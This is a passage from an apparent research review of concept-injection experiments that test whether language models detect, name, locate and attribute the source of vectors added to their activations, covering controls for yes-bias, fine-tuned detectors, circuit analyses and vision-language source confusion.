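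Lederman and Mahowald therefore tried questions closer to the original. In one, the model read a transcript of the experiment and judged whether the researcher had injected a thought into *another* model. It had no evidence either way, but when they injected a thought into the model itself, at many layers it answered "yes" about as often as in the ordinary test. At those layers, a "yes" in the ordinary test is poor evidence that the model detected the injection. At other layers, the model answered "yes" about the other model much less often than about itself, and Lederman and Mahowald at first took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state.

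They later lost confidence in that interpretation. The third-person prompt is much longer than the original, so they wrote equally long versions that asked about the model itself. These also produced few reports at the early layers, so the gap seemed to come from prompt length rather than the difference between self and other. A shorter third-person prompt considerably raised the rate of "yes" answers, although it often remained significantly below the first-person rate.

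Two other controls avoid the problem of length because they keep the statement about 50% of trials and change only what the experimenter claims to do. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it could feel its hands. At the same setting, it agreed on 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, which it never did without an injection. Reports of injected thoughts were more frequent than either of these claims, at roughly 30% to 60% in the layers that Lederman and Mahowald consider reliable.

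How much of that reflects genuine detection depends on how one interprets the answers about hands. A model that has detected something odd, and been told that an experimenter may give it the sensation of hands, could reasonably attribute the oddity to the experimenter. Its "yes" would then be a mistaken explanation of something it had detected. The "yes" about the cow is harder to explain this way, since nothing in the model's own state bears on a cow. Subtracting 16.3% from the detection rate would be too simple, because the model probably starts out more certain about the cow than about itself. Still, a bias towards "yes" in this kind of prompt clearly accounts for some of Qwen's reports.

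Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, avoid the weakness of written answers by measuring the logits themselves. For each question they compute

Δ = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] with injection − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] without

They did this for Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength, once for a question about an injected thought and once for factual questions with the answer "no", such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. If the model detected the injection, Δ should be larger for the first question. Instead, the two values were almost identical at every combination, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006 ± 0.033 logits, so the bias explains the whole effect in this model.

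Hahami and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no tests are unsound for small models in general, although the comparison they report covers only one model. They accept that the problem may not arise in much larger models. Lederman and Mahowald's internal measurements on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B support that possibility. Injection moved the balance between "yes" and "no" towards "yes" on the question about injected thoughts, but on ordinary factual questions it mostly left the balance unchanged or moved it towards "no".

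The geometry of the vectors also provides evidence against a simple bias. If a vector gets a "yes" only because it points partly along a fixed "yes" direction, reversing its sign must push the model towards "no". Macar and colleagues tested this in Gemma3-27B by injecting the difference between two concepts with both signs, A − B and B − A. Among pairs whose concepts the model readily detected on their own, both signs led to reports in 23.3% of cases, which a single direction cannot produce. Lindsey's success with reversed vectors is similar. These results do not rule out a broader bias, in which a disturbance in almost any direction weakens the model's tendency to answer "no" to such questions.

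The model might also claim to detect an injection because doing so lets it talk about the concept. Lindsey invited Opus 4.1 to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues used a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. Their models still detected some injections without false positives.

With these controls, the evidence for detection is strongest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma3-27B, and partial in Qwen3-235B at some layers. Llama 3.1 405B passed the test with factual questions, but Lederman and Mahowald ran their hands and cow controls mainly on Qwen. Lindsey's experiments on Opus 4.1 did not include those closer questions either. Even where a bias towards "yes" does not explain the results, the model may be responding to any irregularity, as Singh and colleagues argue from prompts that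 tell a model it is obsessed with something.

### Training models to detect injections

A model that fails these tests can often learn to pass them. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect injections of 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 new concepts. Detection rose from 7.9% to 95.5% in Qwen 2.5 32B and from 0% to 90.8% in Gemma 2 9B, but Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the models gave a false positive on clean inputs.

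Rivera and Africa explain why this should be learnable with a standard result about detecting signals. Suppose that the activations at one point in the network vary from prompt to prompt around an average μ, with covariance Σ (a matrix that describes how much they vary in each direction). If the injected vector is v and the resulting state is h', the best detector computes

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h' − μ)

and answers "yes" when s exceeds a threshold. This measures how far the state has moved along v, with less weight on directions in which it varies a lot anyway. Injection at strength α raises the average of s by α√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) standard deviations. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the detector finds about 9% of injections when the shift is one standard deviation, 37% when it is two and 95% when it is four. Detection should therefore improve steeply with strength. In Gemma 2 9B it rose from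 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

The formula describes a linear probe, and fine-tuning in effect teaches the model to compute something similar and report the result in a sentence. The formula also implies that detection will depend on a vector's direction. Rivera and Africa tested this with vectors of equal length computed by other methods. The trained Gemma detected 91% of the vectors from a logistic regression, which pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors (cosine similarity 0.86). It detected 1% of those from a principal component analysis (cosine similarity 0.29) and none of the random ones. The model had not learned to detect irregularities in general. The result for random vectors is weaker evidence of this, because an eighth of the training examples contained noise that the model learned to ignore.

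Detection also did not help the models resist the injections. Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, and all five models they tested gave those answers more often after training than before, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This was partly because untrained models often produced nonsense under strong injections, while trained models gave fluent but wrong answers. The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, dropped from 82.8% to 13.0%, although scaling the learned changes down by a tenth raised it to 33.2% with no loss of detection.

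Hahami and colleagues trained smaller models to give the number of the one sentence in ten that has an injection, a task where a general push towards "yes" cannot help. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama could pick the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time at its best layer and strength, even though its answers to the yes-or-no question had carried no information. This ability is different from detection as defined here, because the prompt states that one sentence has an injected thought, so the model never has to decide whether there is one.

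Training raised accuracy on ten sentences, averaged over layers and injection strengths, from 9.6% to 60.6% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama and from 16.8% to 28.3% in the 8-billion one, where chance is 10%. The smaller model reached only 14.9% when Hahami and colleagues trained it with random noise, and 28.2% when they always injected at the same layer. They also report that the training carried over to a task it did not include, judging which of two sentences has the stronger injection. The 1-billion model's average on that task rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But it reached 100% at its best combinations of layer and strength, so some of the learning seems to have transferred.

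None of this shows what the models could do before the training. Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their tests because the training may install a mechanism for the task. Rivera and Africa find that Gemma already transforms injected vectors in a similar way before fine-tuning, and they think fine-tuning redirects an existing process towards a report. Macar and colleagues tested for an existing ability more cleanly by training only a single vector, which is added to the model's activations on every trial. Detection of new concepts rose by 75 percentage points without more false positives. The vector is the same with and without an injection, so it cannot indicate whether one occurred, and that information must come from the rest of the network, which they left unchanged.

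That kind of hidden sensitivity may not extend to every state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour, and the model could be trained to name the state without error. Without such training, the model reported the state no more often than matched controls under any protocol, apart from a single excess of 2.2 percentage points.

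## Locating and naming what was injected

If researchers inject a bread vector and the model answers that it detects a thought about bread, the model has both reported an injection and named the concept. The researchers could also ask at which word they injected the vector. Lindsey's success rate combines detection with naming and leaves out location, so it cannot show that a model has one of these abilities without the others, as some models do. The 8-billion-parameter Llama that Hahami and colleagues tested usually picked the sentence with the injection, although its yes-or-no answers carried no information about whether there was one. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text, reports 61% of injections but names only 3% of the concepts.

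### Why a correct name is weak evidence

A model can also name a concept without detecting the injection, because the injected vector makes the model more likely to produce the word. Macar and colleagues measure this effect by supplying the start of the answer ("Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about") and letting the model finish it. With an injection at layer 37 of 62 and a strength of 4, Gemma3-27B completed the sentence with the right concept on 57.7% of trials. Without the supplied words, it reported an injection on only 39.5%.

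*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes the same kind of test on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, models that carry information forward in a recurrent state. After the evaluator supplied a similar opening, the injected word was the most likely next token for 49 of 101 words in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. Without an injection, one of these words, "lightning", ranked 18,967th in one model and 25,338th in the other. The vector clearly made the injected word more likely, but the paper notes that this does not establish spontaneous detection, because the evaluator supplied the "yes".

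A naming rate therefore means little unless we know how often the same vector produces the same word in answer to another question. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured this in six models that take images and text. They showed each model a plain grey image and injected a concept vector while it wrote its answer. One prompt asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was. The other asked for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind, and did not mention injections. One of the six, LLaVA-1.5-7B, did not follow the second prompt. The other five gave these results:

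| Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the concept | Names the concept as the first word that comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |

Only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts. It gave the exact word for about 70% of the injections it reported, and it did almost as well on 100 concepts that were not used to choose the layer and strength. In contrast, the vector made Qwen3.5-4B produce the concept on a fifth of trials, but the model almost never reported an injection.

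The comparison has a weakness, because the default answers to the two questions may differ in strength. If a vector raises the logit of "bread" by 5, "bread" becomes the top answer when the strongest alternative was 3 ahead, but not when it was 8 ahead. So if the question about "the first word that comes to mind" has a stronger default answer than the question about "the injected thought", the same vector will produce more correct names in answer to the question about thoughts, even if the model has recognised nothing. A gap of 31% to 3% is large, but a single comparison question cannot rule out this explanation.

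### Wrong guesses, hints and timing

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, a model names the right concept because the vector has steered it towards the word. Correct naming peaked at 13.9% of coherent answers in Qwen and 12.9% in Llama. Qwen detected injections most often at layer 30 but named concepts correctly most often at layer 70. At layer 30, it can have named the right concept in at most about a quarter of its detections, even though the grader was told to be very lenient and accept related words, such as "hamburger" for "food".

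When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen may be falling back on a standard example of a word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word. That explanation is incomplete, because Llama gives "apple" only 0.01% in answer to the same request. Without an injection, the injection prompt never raised the probability of "apple" in Qwen above 0.014% at any layer. Lederman and Mahowald leave the cause open. Even when "apple" is excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses were on average more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

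They take the lack of any connection between wrong guesses and injected concepts as evidence that detection ignores content. However, their scoring partly guarantees this result. If the injected concept is "cold" and Qwen answers "snow", the grader marks the answer correct, so near misses are never counted as wrong guesses. The low rate of correct naming is better evidence, because it is low even though near misses count as correct.

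Another experiment tested whether naming can change without a matching change in detection. In the usual prompt, the model's reply to the explanation of the experiment is "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced this reply with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." Neither model gave a false positive on controls, so the odd reply alone did not make them report an injection. With an injection, the hint from this word raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in naming was 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its largest gain in detection was 11.4 points. Llama's largest gains were 9.3 and 7.8 points. The models evidently used the visible word to name the concept. But a model whose detector registered some content could use the hint too, so the experiment separates naming from detection without showing that the detector registers no content.

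Stopping the injection before the answer gives more direct evidence of steering. As the previous section described, this hardly changed how often Qwen reported an injection. But for injections at layers 50 to 90, it made Qwen mention the concept much less often, so much of the naming there depended on the vector acting while the model wrote. At layers 20 to 40, it made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Correct names were uncommon at those layers, and any that did occur probably came from what the injection had left in the key-value cache.

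Lederman and Mahowald then measured how far into an answer Qwen named a concept. They injected concepts at layers 20 to 35, where Qwen answered "yes" about itself more often than about another model. They now attribute that gap largely to prompt length. The first words of an answer often settled whether Qwen claimed to detect something. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for layer 35.

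They suggest that Qwen answers "apple" unless the steering has time to push it towards the right word. Since stopping the injection early made little difference at these layers, the push would have to come mostly from traces the injection left in the question. But correct names would be delayed in the same way if Qwen were slowly but genuinely reading those traces. The timing is therefore good evidence that Qwen settles the two answers at different moments, but weaker evidence about how it finds the right word.

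### How Gemma3-27B detects an injection

Macar and colleagues searched Gemma3-27B for the components that detection depends on. They injected concepts at layer 37 and then replaced the output of each later component, one at a time, with its average output in runs without an injection. Replacing whole attention layers made little difference. Replacing the MLP at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected run into one without an injection.

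The researchers used transcoders to find out what the MLPs compute. Transcoders are separately trained approximations that split an MLP's output into many features. One group, which the researchers call gate features, pushes the answer towards "no". These features tend to be most active when there is no injection, and they become less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector's sign is normal or reversed. Many of them respond to text just before or within negative answers. The model therefore answers "no" by default, and an injection has to suppress that default before the model will report anything.

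The researchers tested this by resetting the strongest gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones, the model reported an injection on up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no comparable effect. Gemma seems to report an injection mainly because the injection weakens the support for answering "no".

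Macar and colleagues call the features that switch off the gates evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the state moves further in a particular direction. Some are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions in text. No small group of carriers is essential, but removing all the carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity under injection.

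In a simplified example, a gate has an activity of 10 without an injection, and each carrier subtracts its own activity from it. Injecting bread activates two food carriers at 4 and 3, while injecting granite activates a geology carrier at 5 and a general one at 2. Both injections reduce the gate to 3, so a later layer that receives only the gate's activity can detect a change but can't distinguish bread from granite.

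Detection can therefore depend heavily on the injected concept. Gemma detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none, because some concepts suppress the gates much more than others. Such a detector is "content-agnostic" only in that its output reveals little about the concept.

The circuit also helps explain why post-training matters. The gates respond much more weakly to injections in the base model, which could not tell injection trials from controls. In OLMo, where the ability first appeared with DPO, Macar and colleagues found that the comparison between better and worse answers was essential. After further training on the better answers alone, the model reported injections 13.5 percentage points *less* often on injection trials than on controls. When they applied DPO to the base model without the supervised stage, it reported injections 8.4 points more often on injection trials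 than on controls.

Removing the refusal direction raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% but left the gates' pattern intact, so the gates are not simply part of refusal. The share of injections that Gemma both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Gemma named 43% of the injections it detected before the change and 38% after it, so it became no better at naming the ones it detected.

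The single trained vector described in the previous section also affected naming less than detection. It raised the naming rate after a supplied "yes" by 21.9 percentage points, compared with about 75 for detection. It improved naming over a narrower range of layers too, even though its training examples named the concept. The vector suppresses the most important gate, and Macar and colleagues think it mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already registers.

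Naming seems to be only partly separate from this circuit. Detection is highest for injections in the middle layers, while naming after a supplied "yes" keeps improving towards the late layers. Resetting the gates cut detection by about three quarters but reduced this kind of naming by only about a fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls the mechanisms for naming "largely distinct" from those for detection, whereas its conference abstract calls the circuitry "partially distinct". The more cautious wording seems better, because the gates do affect naming somewhat and, for injections in mid-to-late layers, Gemma tends to name best the concepts that it detects best. The paper also concentrates on detection and does not map naming in similar detail.

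### Saying where the injection was made

Asking a model where a concept was injected avoids part of the problem with asking it to name the concept. In the position task described earlier, the model gives the label of the injected token or answers "none". A bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason for it to make the label "6" more likely. Zou and colleagues read the answer from the logits before the model had written anything, so the model could not draw on odd words in its own output.

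They used digits, letters and number words as labels, in their normal order and shuffled. Averaged over these six versions, the results were:

| Model | Names the right position | Answers "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. These figures apply only to concepts that did well in an earlier round of selection, and a model can score well on location without reliably detecting whether anything was injected. With shuffled digits, Llama named the right position on 35.7% of injection trials, but it also named a position on 26 of the 30 prompts without an injection.

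The injection took place very early, after the first layer in Llama and Gemma and after the fourth in Qwen. At that depth, adding a vector is close to changing the word that the model reads. Zou and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they replaced the token with the actual concept word instead of injecting a vector. The models named the word's position on at most 11% of trials, so an ordinary word in an unexpected place does not produce the effect. However, the injected vector was several times as long as the original state, which makes it unlike an ordinary word, and this control does not show whether the models could locate a subtler change.

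One of the two groups of attention heads affects whether the model reports an injection, and the other affects which position it gives, similar to the split between detection and naming in Gemma3-27B. Resetting 32 "gate heads" to their uninjected values raised the rate of "none" answers on injection trials from 24–38% to 61–82%. Only one or two "router heads" in each model guide the choice of position. They take information from the token just after the injected one. When they were forced to attend to the token after a different candidate, Qwen gave the new position on 63% of trials, Llama on 70% and Gemma on 36%. Gemma still gave the original position on 28%, so its router heads do not control the choice alone.

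In the clearest test, Zou and colleagues took a run without an injection and gave it the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models' answers matched the injection position from the router heads' run on 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run on only 3% to 5%.

Attention heads matter in this task, while Macar and colleagues found that detection depends on MLPs. These results need not conflict, because Zou and colleagues inject at a single earlier token, and only attention can bring information from there to the position where the answer begins. In the usual experiment, the vector is also present at that position, so an MLP can respond to it directly. The two studies also use different models and inject at different depths.

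### How much content reaches the report

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide the main evidence that a model can access the content of an injection after it has ended. They asked their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Answers read from the model's later layers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of the 3.17 bits that perfect identification would give. The model had to answer with a digit, so a general tendency to say an injected word such as "bread" could not directly produce the right choice.

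Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of steering persist. If traces of bread remain in the cache, the list's entry for bread may fit them better than the other entries, even if the model doesn't recognise that anyone put them there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also report that the information about the concept was greatest under a prompt where detection was at chance. Across their 24 prompts, detection and identification did tend to rise together in this Qwen model (a correlation of 0.68), but they found no significant relation in the two larger models they tested.

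Random vectors fail in the position task, so Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to what researchers inject and not just to the injection itself. They also found that the gate heads respond more strongly to concepts that the models locate well, mainly because the heads read those changes better and less because the changes are larger. Their conclusion sounds opposed to Lederman and Mahowald's, but a detector can be selective without passing on information about what set it off. A smoke alarm that ignores steam is selective, but its sound doesn't indicate what is burning. The evidence carriers in Gemma3-27B suggest how a model could work in the same way.

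Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with Nisbett and Wilson's account of human confabulation fits Qwen3-235B, which often reports an injection correctly but then names the concept as "apple". It fits Gemma3-27B less well, because Gemma named the right concept for most of the injections it reported in Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' test.

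## Telling an injected concept from one in the input

A model can report that something is unusual, name it correctly and still be wrong about where it came from. The concept of bread may be active because the text mentions bread, because the text mentions flour and an oven, which the model connects to bread, or because a researcher has added a bread vector. For injections, source attribution means identifying whether an active concept came from the input or from a change to the activations.

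People have a similar problem when they try to remember whether they locked the door or only meant to. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one's own mind produced. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye wrote about it in a 1981 article. The comparison with language models is loose, since a model has neither read an injected concept nor arrived at it by itself.

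A model can detect that its state is unusual without identifying the cause. Lindsey's detection experiment has only ordinary trials and injection trials, so, as Singh and colleagues point out, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that detects only unusual states would therefore score as well as one that recognises injections. Researchers can distinguish these abilities by making the state unusual through the input alone, or by asking the model about the input as well as the injection.

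### Naming the thought and copying the sentence

Lindsey considered whether an injection might make a model hallucinate text. The worry is reasonable because he computes his vectors from the model's responses to text. He paired 50 sentences with unrelated words and injected each word's vector only over the tokens of its sentence. For example, he injected the vector for "bread" over "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked the model either to say what word it thought about when it read the line or to repeat the line. Both requests included the words "Answer immediately."

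A second model graded the word by choosing its closest match from a list of ten that included the injected word, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The copy had to match the sentence word for word. A pair counted as a success only if both answers were correct.

At intermediate strengths, Claude Opus 4.1 could do both, and it did best at the same layer as in the detection experiment. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 scored highest, and Lindsey reports that all the models scored well above the 10% expected by chance. But he gives each model's score at its best layer and strength, so 10% is too low a baseline. If a model copied perfectly and guessed the word on 50 trials at each of 50 settings, its best setting would typically reach about 20% by luck. Lindsey also observed informally that the Opus models did substantially worse without "Answer immediately" in the prompt. He treats the result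 as proof that the ability exists under these conditions and makes no claim about how general it is.

The copying shows that the injection did not overwrite the sentence the model was given. But a model can keep the two contents apart without identifying where each came from. Lindsey makes the two requests in separate conversations, and each request indicates which content he wants, so the model never has to report that bread was missing from the sentence. It could succeed by treating "bread" as an ordinary association with a crooked painting. Another of Lindsey's sentences is "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", and a model given that sentence without any injection might well answer "bread" to the same question.

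Lindsey's explanation doesn't require labelling either. He suggests that different attention heads retrieve the words and the injected concept, perhaps because the words are available in early layers and the concept in later ones. The model would then only have to use the right heads for each request, and he notes that models must make this kind of selection in many other tasks.

### An obsession that comes from the prompt

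Singh and colleagues test labelling more directly by making a concept prominent through text instead of injection. They begin the prompt with about twenty statements such as "You are obsessed with sushi". They call this the gaslight condition and use it with 32 concepts, alongside injection trials and ordinary controls.

In the two-way version, the model must say whether the researchers injected a thought or did nothing. The correct answer to the obsession prompt is that they did not inject one. Three of the models claimed an injection at these rates:

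| Model | Nothing done | Injection | Obsession prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma was over four times as likely to claim an injection when the text pushed it towards a concept as when the researchers injected one. Llama-3.1-8B claimed one about equally often in both cases. These errors are hard to interpret because the two-way version has no answer that fits the obsession prompt well. A model told that it can't stop thinking about sushi might choose "injected thought" as the nearest description.

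The three-way version removes most of this ambiguity. The researchers explain that on a third of trials they will inject a thought, on a third they will manipulate the prompt to make the model talk about a certain word, and on the rest they will do nothing. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the better detectors in the ordinary test, gave these answers when they laid out the instructions as a conversation:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
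|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a thought | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsession prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model answered "injection" and "prompt manipulation" about equally often. Singh and colleagues conclude that it cannot reliably tell the two apart. Its answers do contain some information about the source, because it answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after the obsession prompt. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, an answer of "injection" is right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. An answer of "prompt manipulation" is right only 32% of the time, and the model gives it more often after an injection than after a real prompt manipulation.

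The model could have recognised the obsession trials by reading the prompt, without introspection. Yet its answer on more than half of them was that the researchers had done nothing. These errors are partly failures to connect the odd statements with the phrase "manipulate the prompt", and they don't measure the model's access to its own activations. The injection trials are more informative. Nothing in the text could explain the injected concept, but the model still attributed it to the prompt on 37.6% of them. A model that checked the active concept against what it had read would not do this.

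The other models did no better. When the instructions for the three-way test came in a single message, Llama-3.1-8B answered "injection" on 28.9% of injection trials and 30.9% of obsession trials. Several models did not clearly reproduce Lindsey's basic effect, so their three-way results are little evidence of whether they can tell the sources apart. Qwen2.5-72B answered "nothing" almost regardless of what the researchers did. Qwen3-32B detected injections when the instructions came in a single message, but not when the same content took the form of a conversation. The models that did reproduce the basic effect did not reliably distinguish the two interventions in the three-way test.

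A poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failure, because Singh and colleagues tried several layers and reported the setting at which the model was most often correct. In the main results for Llama-3.1-70B, they injected at layer 2 of 80, much earlier than Lindsey's best layer. This may have made the task harder, since almost the whole network then processed the vector much as it processes words, but they also tried later layers.

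They caution that source attribution is also distinct from second-order representation. A model could pass the three-way test without representing its own states, by answering "prompt manipulation" if the text insists on a topic and otherwise applying the norm threshold described earlier. Conversely, a model could represent that its processing is abnormal without knowing why. A model that reacts to both the injection and the obsession prompt shows some of the generalisation that Singh and colleagues look for in such a representation. Failing the three-way test is therefore evidence against a specific awareness of injections, but not against every kind of self-monitoring.

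### Seen or thought

Models that take images allow a clearer test, because an object is either in the picture or not. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, whose naming results appear in the previous section, also asked each model for the main object it saw. They told the models in the prompt that an injected thought is separate from the image. If they inject a bread vector while showing a plain grey image, the model should answer that it sees nothing, that there is an injection, and that the injection is about bread.

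Gemma3-27B got all of this right on 34.7% of trials, scored with a looser match for the concept's name than the exact one used earlier. Here the researchers injected the concept at layer 37 while the model wrote its answer, using a vector 20% as long as the state they added it to. On 22.7% of trials, the model reported the injected concept as the object in the grey image. It never did so at half that injection strength, but did so on 51% of trials at twice the strength. A stronger injection therefore made the concept more prominent without making its source any clearer.

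A real object in the image made the task much harder. When the picture showed something unrelated to the injected concept, Gemma's detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and the share of trials on which it identified the thought without claiming to see it fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Photographs had the same effect. When the concept was injected at layer 33 with an object present, the model still reported an injection on 45% of trials, but it correctly attributed both the concept and the object on only 9%. When the injected concept matched the object in the image, the model nearly always said it saw the object and seldom also reported a thought.

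Models can also make the opposite error, reporting a concept they inferred from an image as one that an experimenter injected. With a reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought on 93% of images that showed an object. The thoughts it reported were its own associations with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. InternVL3.5-8B made the same error under the standard prompt on 150 of 151 images.

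Small changes to the prompt also affected which source Gemma attributed the same content to. When the researchers removed the sentence about thoughts being separate from the image, Gemma's rate of correct attribution fell from 34.7% to 10%, and it claimed to see the injected concept on 65% of trials. When they asked about the injection before asking about the image, correct attribution fell to zero. None of these versions produced a false report in 62 trials without an injection, so a low false positive rate doesn't indicate whether a model will identify the source correctly.

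A model can fail to report an injected concept for different reasons. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues computed a direction that separates states leading to "yes" from states leading to "no", and added it at layer 45. When the injection question came first, this raised correct attribution from zero to 38.7%, so the model had kept the content but failed to report it. When they used the same direction with a version of Lindsey's introduction, the model said "yes" more often, but correct attribution reached only 2.7%, and on 49% of trials the model still claimed to see the concept. Under that prompt, it seems to have treated the concept as part of the image.

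Where the vector enters matters as well. The researchers also injected into the 256 tokens that carry the image through the language model, and into the vision encoder, the separate network that turns the picture into those tokens. For these injections they computed concept vectors from the model's response to pictures. With a grey image, Gemma gave these answers:

| Place and type of vector | Claims to see the concept | Reports an injection |
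|---|---|---|
| Answer, text vector | 22.7% | 44.7% |
| Image tokens at layer 5, picture vector | 62.0% | 0% |
| Image tokens at layer 21, picture vector | 46.7% | 0% |
| Vision encoder, picture vector | 43.3% | 0% |
| Image tokens at layer 21, random vector | 0% | 46.0% |

The rows differ in strength as well as position, and the random vector was four times as strong as the picture vector at the same layer. Still, the random vector result shows that Gemma can report a disturbance at the image tokens. When the disturbance has a recognisable visual meaning, the model wrongly reports it as something in the picture.

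It is debatable how serious a failure this is. If a vector exactly reproduced the state that a picture of a pizza would cause, that state would contain no evidence of the injection. But the injection at layer 21 leaves the states at earlier layers as the grey image made them, and later tokens can draw on some of that information, so the model had evidence against the pizza that it did not use.

The confusion also occurs in ordinary descriptions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma to caption 108 photographs while they injected a picture vector for an absent object into the image tokens. Gemma mentioned the object in 87% of the captions, and in none without injection. When asked directly whether the object was there, it said "yes" for only 12% to 19% of the photographs with injection and 7% without. The model can evidently answer correctly when asked directly about an object that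 it would wrongly include in a caption.

The other models do not follow a single pattern. LLaVA-1.5-7B reported the injected concept as visible in 48.7% of grey images. But adding an unrelated object to the picture raised its rate of correct attribution from 6.7% to 16%, while the same change nearly eliminated correct attribution in Gemma.

### Which input supplied a fact

These failures might reflect a more basic inability to keep track of where information comes from. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested this without planting any concept. They gave 11 models a photograph together with a caption that described a different scene, and asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. Among answers that clearly came from one of the two, they computed

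selectivity = (answers from the right source − answers from the wrong source) / (all such answers)

If a model answers from the right source 90 times and from the wrong one 10 times, its selectivity is 0.8. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B came close to the maximum of 1. Many of the smaller models did much worse, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero, meaning it answered from the wrong source more often than the right one. The best models can therefore separate two real inputs almost perfectly, even though the larger Gemma often fails to separate an injection from an image. As in Lindsey's test, however, the question specifies the source and the model only has to find the content. Working out the source of given content may be harder.

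Hua and colleagues also investigated how the models do this. Many prompts put markers around the image and a label such as "Caption:" before the text. The three models they examined closely relied on these cues only in part. Removing or swapping the cues lowered selectivity but left it above zero, whereas if the models had used nothing else, removal would have reduced it to zero and swapping would have reversed the answers. The models still answered questions about the image well, but their accuracy on questions about the caption fell to around chance. Inside the model, image tokens differ from text tokens even without markers, but little distinguishes a caption from other text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B hardly needed the markers when the label and the question both called a passage "text", but relied on them heavily when both called the same passage a "document".

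The markers also leave traces in the states of the content they introduce. The researchers ran a model with the markers in place, saved the states at the image and caption tokens, and inserted them into a run without markers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, selectivity for the caption rose from near chance to about 0.6.

Information about the source is therefore part of the activations, and researchers can change it. Hua and colleagues trained two vectors, one to add to the image side and one to the caption side, to make the model answer from the wrong source. When they added these to the markers in the early and middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, selectivity fell close to −1, meaning the model almost always described the caption when asked about the image, and vice versa. An injected concept may cause a similar error by altering the signals a model uses to identify where the concept came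 from. That would fit the picture vectors that Gemma3-27B reported as seen, although nobody has yet traced that error to such signals.

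## Telling where an earlier word or answer came from

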